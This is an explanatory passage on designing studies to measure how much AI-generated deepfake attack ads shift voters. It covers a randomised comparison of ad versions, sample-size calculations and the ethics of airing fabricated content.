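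Comparing races with and without AI-generated ads would remove some of the effect of the national swing, since both groups faced it. But the results would still reflect sponsors' choices about where to use AI, and some races would be in the wrong group because researchers miss the less obvious uses. Polls taken before and after an ad are no better, because a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, several times the ad's likely effect, and other campaign events happen in the same week.

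### A comparison that could answer the question

A randomised test would have to keep the accusation the same and change only how the ad delivers it. The NRSC's Talarico ad would suit this well, because its makers added invented comments to real posts. Researchers could prepare four versions:

- a narrator reads the posts over a photograph of Talarico, as in an ordinary attack ad
- a deepfake of Talarico reads the same posts and adds nothing
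- the deepfake also says "so true" and "this one is touching", as in the real ad
- an unrelated commercial takes the place of the attack.

Comparing the narrator's version with the unrelated commercial would measure the effect of a conventional attack. Comparing the plain deepfake with the narrator's version would measure what the synthetic performance adds, and comparing the two deepfakes would measure what the invented comments add. The researchers could then test each deepfake with no disclaimer, a faint one and a spoken one.

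Streaming television makes such a test possible outside the laboratory, since advertisers can already choose which households see an ad. Researchers would assign households at random and survey them some days later, without mentioning the ad at first. They would need to ask about both Paxton and Talarico to detect any backlash. They should also ask whether respondents believe Talarico said the invented lines, because an ad can create a false belief without changing a vote.

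If the deepfake shifted support for Talarico by one percentage point more than the narrator did, the test would need survey answers from about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Detecting a half-point difference would take four times as many. With 500 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only a difference of about nine points, far more than one ad is likely to produce.

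A smaller experiment could use finer measures, such as a 100-point scale of how people feel about each candidate, and show everyone the ad under controlled conditions. But people in a survey have to watch the ad and usually answer straight afterwards, so the effect looks larger than it would in a campaign. There is no simple way to correct for that, so *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners for their best guess of how much of a 16-point effect from an immigration video would remain a day after people saw it as an unskippable YouTube ad. If a tenth remained, the effect would be 1.6 points.

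The ethical problem is harder to solve than the statistical one. Researchers can tell laboratory participants the truth before they leave, but if they put a fabricated confession on thousands of televisions in October, they could not be sure of correcting it before people voted. They could avoid this by running the test after the election, though voters would then have less reason to care. This concern would not stop campaigns and party committees from testing ads they intend to run anyway. They could withhold an ad from a random tenth of households and compare the two groups' survey answers. Some may already have done so, but they have little reason to publish the results.
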